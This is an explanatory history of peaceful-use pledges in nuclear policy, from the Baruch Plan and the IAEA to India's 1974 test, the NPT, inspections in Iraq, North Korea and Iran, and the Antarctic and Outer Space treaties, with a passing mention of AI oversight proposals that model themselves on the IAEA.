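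Soviet diplomats knew that their own proposal was weak on verification. In October a scientific adviser warned that the country seemed to oppose verification altogether, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files. Stalin agreed in November to add international inspection to the Soviet position, but on 30 December the commission still approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko said that the plan violated the UN Charter, according to the New York Herald Tribune story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

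The following June the Soviet Union proposed regular international inspection of plants that governments would continue to own. The proposal was closer to the safeguards states later accepted than anything in the American plan, but Western governments considered it too weak.

### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946, in Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the American administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet Union was doing the same while trying to learn about the American programme.

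They also find confusion. Officials competed for control of the policy, and much of the public believed in a single "atomic secret" that the country could guard or give away. Baruch spent months on the veto, although Acheson and other critics pointed out that it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, regardless of any Security Council vote. Baruch had told Americans that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

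Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. That is a late recollection, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, but Gromyko's claim fits what Stalin did. The United States was no more willing to disarm. According to *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, American officials feared the Soviet army in Europe and would not surrender the bomb without controls they considered adequate.

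As a result, nobody found out whether international ownership would have worked. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and Britain followed in October 1952. The combined American and Soviet stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower offered a much smaller plan to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The governments principally involved would each give a new international agency some uranium and fissionable material, which can sustain a chain reaction. The agency would store it securely and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity, especially in countries short of power. Contributions could start small. Eisenhower said the plan would avoid the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of trying to set up worldwide inspection.

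Eisenhower hoped that the contributions would eventually reduce the material available for bombs, but he did not offer to stop making weapons or promise not to use them. In his diary two days later, he wrote that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. In March he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had agreed at a National Security Council meeting that the taboo on using atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. He may well have been sincere about peaceful atomic energy, but he did not see it as a substitute for the bomb.

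The programme that followed reversed the thinking of 1946. Lilienthal's group had wanted to keep nations from owning dangerous plants because it did not trust their promises. The United States now helped other nations acquire reactors in return for a promise, after Congress changed the law in August 1954 to allow it. A government that wanted American nuclear material or equipment had to guarantee that it would not use them for atomic weapons, for research on such weapons, or for any other military purpose. The United States set this condition as the supplier, and its officials kept the right to check compliance.

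Help with peaceful atomic energy came quickly. In March 1955 a school for foreign and American nuclear engineers opened at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, with students from about 20 countries. The US government sent technical libraries abroad, each with thousands of unclassified reports. In August about 1,400 delegates from 73 states attended a UN conference in Geneva, where scientists presented more than 1,000 papers, many on work that had recently been secret. Some covered the chemistry of extracting plutonium from used fuel. The Americans brought a working research reactor and sold it to Switzerland afterwards.

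By the end of that year, the United States had signed research agreements with more than 20 governments. A typical agreement let a country lease up to six kilograms of uranium-235, in fuel enriched to no more than 20 per cent, and Washington offered up to $350,000 towards a reactor. The Soviet Union announced its own aid programme in January 1955, beginning with China and its allies in eastern Europe.

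### Supporters and doubters

Supporters expected atomic power to transform poor countries, and Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in 1954 that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". American officials also argued, more cautiously, that other countries would learn the technology anyway, and that a country dependent on American fuel would have to accept conditions it could refuse if it built everything itself. This was a reasonable answer to the 1946 report, which had assumed that rivals would have complete programmes of their own. The argument was weaker for knowledge, because a supplier cannot take back training it has already given.

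In Geneva in May 1954, the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, told Dulles that power reactors produce plutonium, so spreading them would spread the means to make bombs. Dulles had not understood this, and an aide later told him that Molotov was right. In July the State Department replied that it could devise ways to prevent the diversion of material to weapons, and that some peaceful uses involved no weapons material. The Soviet government had insisted on a ban on using atomic weapons before it would negotiate, but it dropped that condition in September and eventually joined the talks because it did not want to leave peaceful atomic energy to the Americans.

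India objected to the safeguards themselves. Homi Bhabha, who led its atomic programme, argued in 1956 that inspection would fall on countries that needed help while countries with bombs escaped it. He also thought that an agency with power over a country's plutonium would have power over its economy. The Soviet Union supported India, although it had warned about diversion two years earlier.

### The Statute of the new agency

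Eighty-one states approved the Statute of the new agency, the IAEA, in October 1956, and it took effect on 29 July 1957. Article II gives the agency two tasks: to expand the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose. The second task is broader than a ban on bombs, because it would also rule out using the agency's fuel in a warship. Some proposals for overseeing AI now use the agency as a model.

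Under Article XI, a state that receives help for a project must promise not to use the help for any military purpose and must accept the safeguards set out in Article XII. The agency may examine the design of a reactor, require records and send inspectors with access "at all times" to relevant places, data and people. After Bhabha objected, France and Switzerland helped to arrange a compromise on plutonium. A state can keep what it needs for its own research and reactors under safeguards, but the agency can require it to deposit any excess. If inspectors find a violation, the agency's governing board reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The board can also stop assistance and ask for the agency's materials back.

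These powers resemble parts of the 1946 plan, but Article III limits them to assistance provided through the agency and other activities that states choose to submit. A member could build a plutonium reactor with its own resources without inspection, and countries that had nuclear weapons could keep making them.

The agency also received much less material than Eisenhower's speech had suggested. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Most governments that wanted reactor fuel still got it directly from a supplier, so they promised Washington or Moscow, rather than the IAEA, that they would use it peacefully.

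## Civil nuclear aid and weapons programmes since 1957

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the desert in Rajasthan. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised both governments that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, and it said the test kept that promise because the explosion was peaceful.

### A reactor, its fuel and its heavy water

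In April 1956, Canada agreed to provide India with a reactor, later known as CIRUS, under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid programme. According to Nonpro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), India supplied the site and the local labour and materials, while Canada paid the external costs of designing, making and installing the reactor. Canada also trained the staff.

The design suited a country that could not enrich uranium, because natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction if heavy water slows the neutrons. Indian engineers built a chemical plant at the same site, Trombay, to extract plutonium from the used fuel.

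Each supplier attached its own condition, and Canada attached another to a power station that it later helped build in Rajasthan.

| What India received | Agreement | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| CIRUS reactor | Canada, April 1956 | Use for peaceful purposes only |
| Up to 100 fuel elements for CIRUS | Canada, letter of February 1960 | Peaceful use only, for the material and any plutonium made with it |
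| Heavy water for CIRUS | United States, March 1960 | Use in "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes" |
| Help with the Rajasthan power station | Canada, 1963, later amended | Use of the fissionable material it produced "only for peaceful purposes" |

None of these conditions mentioned explosions. The Canadian ones were also hard to enforce. In April 1960 a Canadian diplomat, Harry Williamson, showed an American official the letter about fuel in strict confidence. *Safeguards* (1960), the State Department's record of the conversation, describes the letter's terms. India's own atomic energy commission would keep the records and inspect itself. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, even though, by the letter's own account, nobody could tell it apart from plutonium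 made in the Indian fuel beside it.

The American replied that he thought this meant the Canadians had no safeguards. Williamson said off the record that he disagreed with the arrangement. The head of Canada's state reactor company had negotiated it with Homi Bhabha, the leader of India's atomic programme, before the Canadian foreign ministry knew about it. Bhabha had wanted to keep it from his own government.

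Three days later Williamson offered a better defence. The 1956 agreement had contained no safeguards, so Canada had little leverage to add them. If Canada had refused to supply fuel, India would have finished the reactor alone and used only Indian fuel. Canada feared that the reactor would then fail and damage Canada's reputation. Canada had committed itself to the project first and tried to negotiate safeguards later, when walking away would have been damaging.

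### Why an explosion could count as peaceful

Many engineers took peaceful nuclear explosions seriously in 1960, although India's argument sounds legalistic today. The United States had begun a programme called Plowshare in 1957 to study using them to dig harbours and canals and release natural gas from rock. In 1962 it exploded a 104-kiloton device in Nevada that left a crater nearly 400 metres across. The Soviet Union began its own programme in 1965 and carried out about 120 civil explosions, some to create reservoirs or put out burning gas wells.

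When the United States sold India heavy water for "peaceful purposes", American officials were planning to use nuclear explosives for civil engineering. A reader of the contract could reasonably have thought that the phrase referred to the purpose of an explosion rather than the type of device.

By 1970 the American government held that, for a country without nuclear weapons, developing a peaceful nuclear explosive was "tantamount" to developing a weapon (State Department, 1970). The department explained in a telegram that the technology for the two was indistinguishable and that any such device could be used for destruction. On 16 November 1970 the United States gave India a formal note applying this view to plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. According to Firstpost, which draws on declassified records, Indian officials answered that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but were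 free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

Around 1970 India stopped releasing statistics on its plutonium production, and Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned India that Canadian plutonium should not go into any kind of nuclear device. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) documents this exchange. It also includes a February 1972 assessment in which American intelligence analysts predicted that India would probably call a test device "peaceful" and claim that it complied with the agreements.

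The suppliers knew about the loophole and had objected to it more than two years before the test, but they had not persuaded India to accept their reading or gained any way to stop the test.

### Did India break its promise?

On the day of India's nuclear explosion, the American diplomat David Schneider reviewed the record for his ambassador in a cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974). He noted that India had never accepted the American interpretation. He also found "no dissimulation" in India's public statements, in which the government had said that peaceful explosions were under study without saying what it would do.

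The wording and the practice of 1960 favour India. A buyer does not usually lose a right because the seller announces a narrower view of the contract ten years later. But after the American note, India could no longer claim a misunderstanding, and it went ahead without resolving the dispute.

Even India's own reading required the purpose to be peaceful, and the evidence on that point is much worse for India. It never used nuclear explosives to dig a canal or a mine. Raja Ramanna, who had led work on the device, said in 1997 that it had been a bomb, and India's next nuclear tests, in 1998, were openly weapons tests. Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in a 2006 report, covered by Dawn, that India by then admitted having tested a weapon design. Some officials may have sincerely wanted both a civil technology and a military option. But if the main purpose was to test a weapon,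 India broke its promise even as India itself interpreted it.

India publicly reinterpreted its pledge and probably broke it in substance, but Pakistan had little reason to care about the difference. According to Dawn, its prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, replied to Indira Gandhi's assurances by saying that capabilities mattered as well as intentions. He had already decided in early 1972 to seek a bomb, after India defeated Pakistan in 1971, so India's test strengthened a decision he had made for other reasons.

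### How the suppliers responded

Canada stopped providing reactor fuel and equipment. The Soviet Union had tried to discourage the test but did not criticise it afterwards, and it supplied what Canada would not. Cutting off a customer is a much smaller penalty if the customer can buy elsewhere.

The United States hesitated, partly to protect another reactor project. It was supplying fuel for a power station at Tarapur, near Bombay, and wanted fresh assurances about the plutonium made there. In August 1974 an official at the US Atomic Energy Commission argued for raising CIRUS as well. The official's memo, *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974), said that India had apparently done exactly what the 1970 note warned against, and that other possible nuclear powers were watching the response, but advised waiting until the Tarapur talks were over.

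Exporting countries then tried to narrow the differences between their export rules. In 1974 the Zangger Committee published its export list, and a second group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began to agree common rules for sensitive exports. Suppliers also changed the wording of peaceful-use promises. India's later safeguards agreement with the IAEA requires peaceful use and separately forbids using the covered items to make "any nuclear explosive device", so an inspector no longer has to decide what an explosion was for.

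India's exclusion ended in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the rule that buyers not recognised as nuclear-weapon states must accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Canada itself agreed in 2026 to sell India uranium for years to come, according to The Tribune's *India, Canada ink $2.6 bn uranium supply pact, vow to expand trade*.

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

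The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, bans members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them or "other nuclear explosive devices", whatever the intended use. In return, Article V offered these members the benefits of civil nuclear explosions, which states that already had the bomb would provide at low cost. Members made little use of the offer because such explosions left radioactive contamination and were rarely cheaper than ordinary methods.

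India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, objecting that it let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them while all other members gave up the option. Those five promise not to help others get the bomb, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. The other members accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material and gain a recognised right to civil nuclear technology.

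That right includes enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, the two activities that the American planners of 1946 most wanted to take away from nations. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risks, points out in Asterisk that a country can therefore come very close to having a weapon without breaking the rules. The treaty also lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests".

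France and China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, and several states with active weapons programmes also stayed out for many years. The treaty now has about 190 parties, and nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than many expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Robichaud credits this partly to the treaty and partly to security guarantees, sanctions, the threat of force, and a growing belief that nuclear weapons were not worth having. It is therefore hard to say how many members kept their promise because of the treaty and how many would not have built a bomb anyway.

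### What accounting can and cannot find

IAEA inspectors start from a declaration. A state reports its nuclear material and the design of the plants that handle it. Operators measure what enters and leaves each plant, and at intervals they stop to take stock. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved material between visits. The central calculation is a balance:

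*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Imperfect measurement can produce a result above zero even when nothing is missing, because plutonium sticks to pipes, leaves in waste and varies in concentration, and instruments are never exact.

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need to make a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. A plant that handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year might measure its yearly balance with an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 1 per cent, or 8 kilograms. The balance would then show an apparent loss of 8 kilograms or more about one year in six, even if nobody had taken anything.

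An inspector who raised the alarm at every apparent loss would accuse many honest operators. To keep false alarms to one year in twenty, the inspector must ignore apparent losses below about 13 kilograms. But then a theft of 8 kilograms would trigger the alarm only about a quarter of the time. A theft would have to reach about 26 kilograms, more than three significant quantities, to have a 95 per cent chance of being detected. Detecting an 8-kilogram loss that reliably would require a measurement uncertainty of about 0.3 per cent.

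With monthly stocktaking, the same 1 per cent uncertainty is only about 0.7 kilograms, so a sudden loss of 8 kilograms would stand out. A thief could instead take a little each month. If the measurement errors are random, they partly cancel over a year and the total loss still becomes suspicious. But if a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every time, the errors add up and the yearly uncertainty is back to 8 kilograms.

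Canadian officials had this worry about India. Schneider's cable cites a 1972 opinion from Canada's nuclear regulator that India could easily divert enough plutonium for a first device and hide it as scrap or processing losses. Because diversion can be hidden this way, inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring, which are meant to detect the removal itself rather than a discrepancy in the records. But none of these methods can find a plant the state has never declared.

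### Iraq: the undeclared programme

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they found a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors had been visiting regularly. Those inspectors had checked the declared material but were not entitled to search the other buildings.

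After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash plan to extract uranium for a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted it. Iraq had therefore planned to divert material from its inspected programme as well as running a hidden one, though only the hidden programme had got far.

The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further, voluntary agreement. It requires states that accept it to report much more, including nuclear research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors may visit places beyond the declared plants, sometimes at two hours' notice, and take swabs that can reveal traces of enriched uranium or plutonium. By the end of 2025, 144 countries had the protocol in force.

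This led inspectors, who had mainly checked whether a state's declaration was correct, to also check whether it was complete. They can never prove that a country has no secret plant, but a state that builds one must now hide more people, purchases and traces.

### North Korea: leaving the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but accepted safeguards only in 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Samples taken by IAEA inspectors indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, which suggested that it had more than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to examine two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, North Korea refused.

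In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. An agreement with the United States in 1994 froze its known plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. That agreement collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of running a separate enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, arguing that only one day of the 1993 notice period remained. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

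The inspectors did their job under the safeguards system by noticing North Korea's false declaration within months. But North Korea did not comply, and years of bargaining followed. After withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it could claim that its weapons broke no promise, although it had built up the means to make them while still a member. Other governments dispute whether the withdrawal was valid, but this has had no effect on the weapons.

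### Iran: when inspectors lose access

Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and has always said that its programme is peaceful. In 2002 an opposition group revealed an enrichment site at Natanz that Iran had not declared, and in 2005 the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement. A deal with six powers in 2015 limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent uranium-235, a level suitable for power stations, and allowed closer inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60 per cent. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, but most of the work needed to reach that level is complete by 60 per cent.

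No treaty clause forbids enriching uranium to 60 per cent as such. Iran could therefore call its stockpile lawful, though other governments saw few civilian reasons for it. In practice, inspectors needed to establish where the material was.

That question became much harder in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June, as the attacks began. With further enrichment, this could be enough for up to ten weapons, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that the figure is a dated estimate, and that nobody outside Iran can say how much remains or where. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the attacks. The inspection planned for 13 June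 never took place, and inspectors still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

A second war began in February 2026 and brought more strikes. Inspectors visited the power station at Bushehr in September 2026, but not the bombed sites. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, for the first time in 20 years. In November, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency proposed a gradual return of inspectors and reported that, without access, it could not tell whether Iran had diverted declared material.

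On 15 November, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused access to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met. He suggested that the agency wanted to measure how well American weapons had worked. The suspicion is convenient for Iran, but an attacker would learn something about the damage from an inspector's report on a bombed building. Other Iranian officials maintain that the country has kept its obligations.

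The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no effort since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. Satellites can photograph large buildings, so this is useful evidence about the plants, but it reveals little about containers of uranium that could fit in a few vehicles. The lack of access means nobody can say with confidence whether Iran has kept its pledge, but it does not show that Iran has diverted anything.

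### Does civil aid spread nuclear weapons?

These are all cases in which something went wrong, so they cannot show whether civil nuclear aid generally makes weapons more likely. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing countries that received aid with countries that did not.

Matthew Fuhrmann compiled more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he found that recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced military threats. He argues that aid trains scientists and lowers the expected cost of a bomb, which makes leaders more willing to try to build one. His count included aid that suppliers usually regard as harmless, such as research reactors and training.

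In work that led to *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Matthew Kroenig studied only transfers of weapon designs, bomb-grade material, and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. He found that states receiving this "sensitive" assistance were more likely to acquire weapons. China's help to Pakistan is a clear example. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied assistance from the IAEA itself. They found that countries receiving projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons, even though the agency's statute requires it to ensure, so far as it is able, that its assistance does not further any military purpose.

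Christoph Bluth and others challenged Fuhrmann's conclusion in a 2010 published exchange. The effect of aid is hard to isolate because suppliers do not hand it out at random. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor, and a government with ambitious scientists may want both. Either would produce a link between aid and weapons even if aid had no effect. Researchers can adjust for wealth, industry and military threats, but they cannot observe a leader's private intentions.

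Weapons programmes are also rare, so relative effects can mislead. Suppose, for illustration, that a country without aid has a 2 in 1,000 chance of starting a programme in any year, and that aid triples it. A hundred recipients would then start about six programmes in a decade instead of two. Those four extra programmes could matter enormously, even though more than 90 of the 100 recipients would not have started one.

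In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller studied countries that pursue nuclear power and concluded that the link with weapons is overstated. A power programme does increase technical ability, but it also attracts attention, so others are more likely to detect a secret weapons effort. A country that depends on imported fuel and equipment for its electricity also has more to lose from sanctions.

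Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of aid. A power station that runs on imported fuel under inspection can make a country easier to monitor and punish, while a research reactor beside a plant that extracts plutonium gives the country material for a bomb. Fuhrmann's broad category includes both. The evidence against sensitive assistance is stronger than that against civil aid in general, because sensitive assistance supplies the part of a bomb that is hardest to make.

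Miller's findings also support American officials' defence of Atoms for Peace, which was that aid let a supplier insist on conditions such as inspection. Williamson made a similar argument about the CIRUS reactor in 1960, but Canada had obtained almost no inspection in return for its help.

India provides a better test, because it had another foreign-supplied project under stricter rules. The reactors at Tarapur ran on American fuel under IAEA safeguards. They also produced plutonium, but India did not use it for the 1974 device. Inspections may have deterred India from diverting it, as may its need for American fuel. But India also had little reason to take that risk, because the uninspected CIRUS reactor at Trombay produced plutonium better suited to a bomb. Operators there could remove fuel early, before less useful forms of plutonium built up.

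## Peaceful-use rules for Antarctica, space and Japan since 1955

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, and it has lasted much better than the reactor-fuel terms that Canada and India settled two months later. Article I states that "Antarctica shall be used for peaceful purposes only" and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", giving bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests as examples. *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, from the American think tank CSIS, warns against treating these examples as a complete list.

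The second paragraph of Article I of *The Antarctic Treaty* allows military personnel and equipment for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose. From 1962 to 1972, the US Navy ran a small nuclear reactor to power McMurdo Station. This was lawful because the treaty bans nuclear explosions and radioactive waste disposal but not nuclear power. Inspectors therefore have to find out what people are doing, since a uniform or a military aircraft is not in itself evidence of a violation.

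### Inspection at any time

Article VII gives inspectors unusually wide access. Each party with full voting rights (now 29) may appoint observers, who can go anywhere in Antarctica at any time. They may inspect stations, equipment, and any ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading. Governments must also give advance notice of their expeditions, their stations and any military personnel or equipment they send, so observers can compare what they find with what was declared. Inspectors who visited Tuwaitha in Iraq before 1991 were not free to look in neighbouring buildings.

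Governments have carried out several hundred inspections in Antarctica since the early 1960s, and no published report is known to have found a military base or a weapons test. In 2020 an Australian team visited several stations and found a high level of compliance, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections*. Inspectors now give much of their attention to environmental rules.

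Inspection coverage is patchy, though. Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station, had not been inspected on the ground since 1983 when the Australians visited. Another Russian station, Soyuz, was not inspected at all until 2010, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Treaty inspections*. The United States made no inspections between 2001 and 2006. No international body is responsible for overseeing the treaty, according to NTI's *Antarctic Treaty*, so an inspection happens only if a government pays for a ship or aircraft and sends people.

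Some equipment also has uses that even a diligent inspector could not detect. A satellite dish that receives weather data can receive military data too, and an inspector cannot tell who uses the signal by looking at the dish.

Even so, the right to inspect probably matters more than one would expect from the number of visits. A government planning a missile site could not know when a rival would arrive, and refusing entry would break the treaty. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that inspections reassure governments that others are not gaining an advantage by cheating. The American planners of 1946 had doubted that inspectors could provide this reassurance about uranium, but Antarctica was easier to inspect because it had no industry in which to hide anything.

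### How much the promise cost

A sceptic can reply that the governments gave up very little. Antarctica is remote and mostly covered in ice, and it has no permanent population. In 1959 neither superpower needed it for defence, and each had more to gain from keeping the other out than from building a military base.

This largely explains why the treaty was easy to sign, but governments did have some military interest in Antarctica. In 1946–47 the United States sent about 4,700 men there to train in polar conditions. Britain, Argentina and Chile claimed overlapping territory, and in 1952 an Argentine party at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British team that was trying to land. Article IV of the treaty addressed this dispute by leaving existing claims as they were. Nothing a government does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken those claims, so a garrison would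 no longer help a claimant's legal case.

In 1982 Britain and Argentina fought a war over the Falkland Islands. The last Argentine outpost surrendered on an island about 60 kilometres north of the Antarctic Treaty's boundary, and neither side took the fighting across that boundary. This is only mild evidence of restraint, because neither had much to gain further south.

States also gave up little at first under the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons, but that ban lapsed after five years. The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date, and its text lets a party leave only through a slow amendment procedure. Since 1991 any party with voting rights has been able to call a conference to review the treaty, and none has done so. The negotiators made a promise that would be awkward to leave later, at a time when states had little temptation to break it. Nobody knows whether the treaty would survive the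 discovery of a real military advantage in Antarctica.

### One treaty, two rules for space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 borrowed much of this language, but only for the Moon and other celestial bodies. *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, a US State Department account, describes two separate restrictions in Article IV. One forbids nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. The other reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres there.

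| | Antarctica | Moon and other celestial bodies | Earth orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule on use | Peaceful purposes only | Exclusively peaceful purposes | None in the arms control article |
| Weapons | No tests of any weapon | No weapons of mass destruction, no tests of any weapon | No weapons of mass destruction |
| Military personnel | Allowed for peaceful work | Allowed for peaceful work | No restriction |
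| Access for other parties | At any time | By visit, after advance notice, if access is mutual | None |

The Outer Space Treaty does not mention spy satellites or conventional weapons in orbit. It also lets a nuclear missile pass through space on its way to a target, as the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes. The same page reports that some analysts read the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes as a ban on all weapons in space. That reading is hard to accept, because the drafters would not have needed a separate rule for the most destructive weapons if "peaceful" already excluded every weapon from orbit. A 1978 study, the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, likewise concluded that the "exclusively" peaceful rule covers the Moon and presumably not Earth orbit, though it noted that other articles apply peaceful use to space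 as a whole.

### How "peaceful" came to mean "non-aggressive"

The American definition of "peaceful" took shape before the Outer Space Treaty. The 1958 law that created NASA declared that American activities in space should serve peaceful purposes. The same section gave military space work to the Defense Department, so Congress evidently saw no contradiction between the two. By August 1960 the United States was recovering film from spy satellites.

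The Soviet Union called US satellite reconnaissance espionage, and in 1962 it proposed a declaration that would have outlawed it. That December, Senator Albert Gore Sr., speaking for the United States at the United Nations, defined peaceful purposes as "non-aggressive and beneficial". Under this definition, a military satellite was acceptable if it did not breach the UN Charter, which forbids the aggressive use of force. The Soviet Union had by then begun flying its own spy satellites, and in 1963 it dropped its demand for a ban.

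Both superpowers were using military satellites when they negotiated the treaty, and they wrote the orbital rule to allow them. Neither was redefining an earlier promise to keep orbit free of military activity, although some critics regard the American reading as a trick. Still, anyone who took "space for peaceful purposes" to mean that space would be demilitarised had been given a wrong impression, and governments did little to correct it.

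The narrower promise soon proved hard to apply to a missile that the Soviet Union was testing. The missile was designed to put a nuclear warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it had completed one circuit. In November 1967, a month after the treaty took effect, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the tests did not violate it. The missile did not complete an orbit, and there was no reason to think that the test vehicles carried nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union later deployed the weapon. McNamara's reading was generous, but it avoided a dispute that he could have settled only by looking inside a Soviet warhead.

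No government is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit. The treaty provides for no inspection of satellites, so the better explanation is probably that such weapons have limited military use. Missiles based on land or in submarines are cheaper to maintain and easier to control, and a nuclear explosion in orbit would damage the attacker's satellites along with everyone else's. A country with fewer satellites to lose could decide differently. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia denied it, and in April it vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on states not to develop such weapons. The rule for the Moon has not been tested in a comparable way, because nobody has yet had a practical reason to put a base or a weapon there.

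### Japan's atomic energy law

Japan made its promises in a domestic law and in parliamentary resolutions. It had much stronger reasons to reconsider them, because its neighbors China, Russia and North Korea all have nuclear weapons.

In 1955, ten years after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Japanese parliament passed an act that limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. Another law gives the limit practical force by stopping regulators from licensing a reactor that might serve other purposes. In 2012 parliament added national security to the aims of nuclear safety policy, which alarmed critics in Japan and South Korea. The government replied that it had no military use in mind, and the limit remains in Article 2 of the current text (Japanese Law Translation, *Atomic Energy Basic Act*, 1955).

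The act did not stop Japan from acquiring the material for a bomb. Japan chose to extract plutonium from used fuel and burn it in reactors, but reactors consumed it much more slowly than planned. At the end of 2024 Japan owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, of which between 8 and 9 tonnes were in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The IAEA's figure for a first bomb is 8 kilograms, so the plutonium in Japan alone is enough for more than 1,000.

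All of Japan's nuclear material is under safeguards, and the IAEA has repeatedly concluded that it remains in peaceful use. The long-delayed Rokkasho plant is designed to separate up to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and accounting there would leave a wide margin of error. Confidence that no plutonium had been diverted would also depend on resident inspectors and on the large number of people who would have to keep a diversion secret.

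Japan's alliance with the United States explains why it has not built nuclear weapons at least as much as its law does. In the late 1960s Japanese officials commissioned a secret study of nuclear weapons, which concluded that Japan could build them but would harm its diplomacy and gain little security. Japan already had an American promise of nuclear protection. It also depended on the United States for enriched uranium and needed American consent to extract plutonium from American-supplied fuel. Building a bomb would have risked both the protection and the electricity supply.

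### A test based on what civilians use

The same act limits Japan's navy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not ban nuclear-powered submarines, but Japanese governments have interpreted their own law more strictly. As 胡允怡 (2026) reported for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, the science minister, Kiichi Aichi, told parliament in 1965 that the navy could not use nuclear propulsion because it had not become common in ordinary ships.

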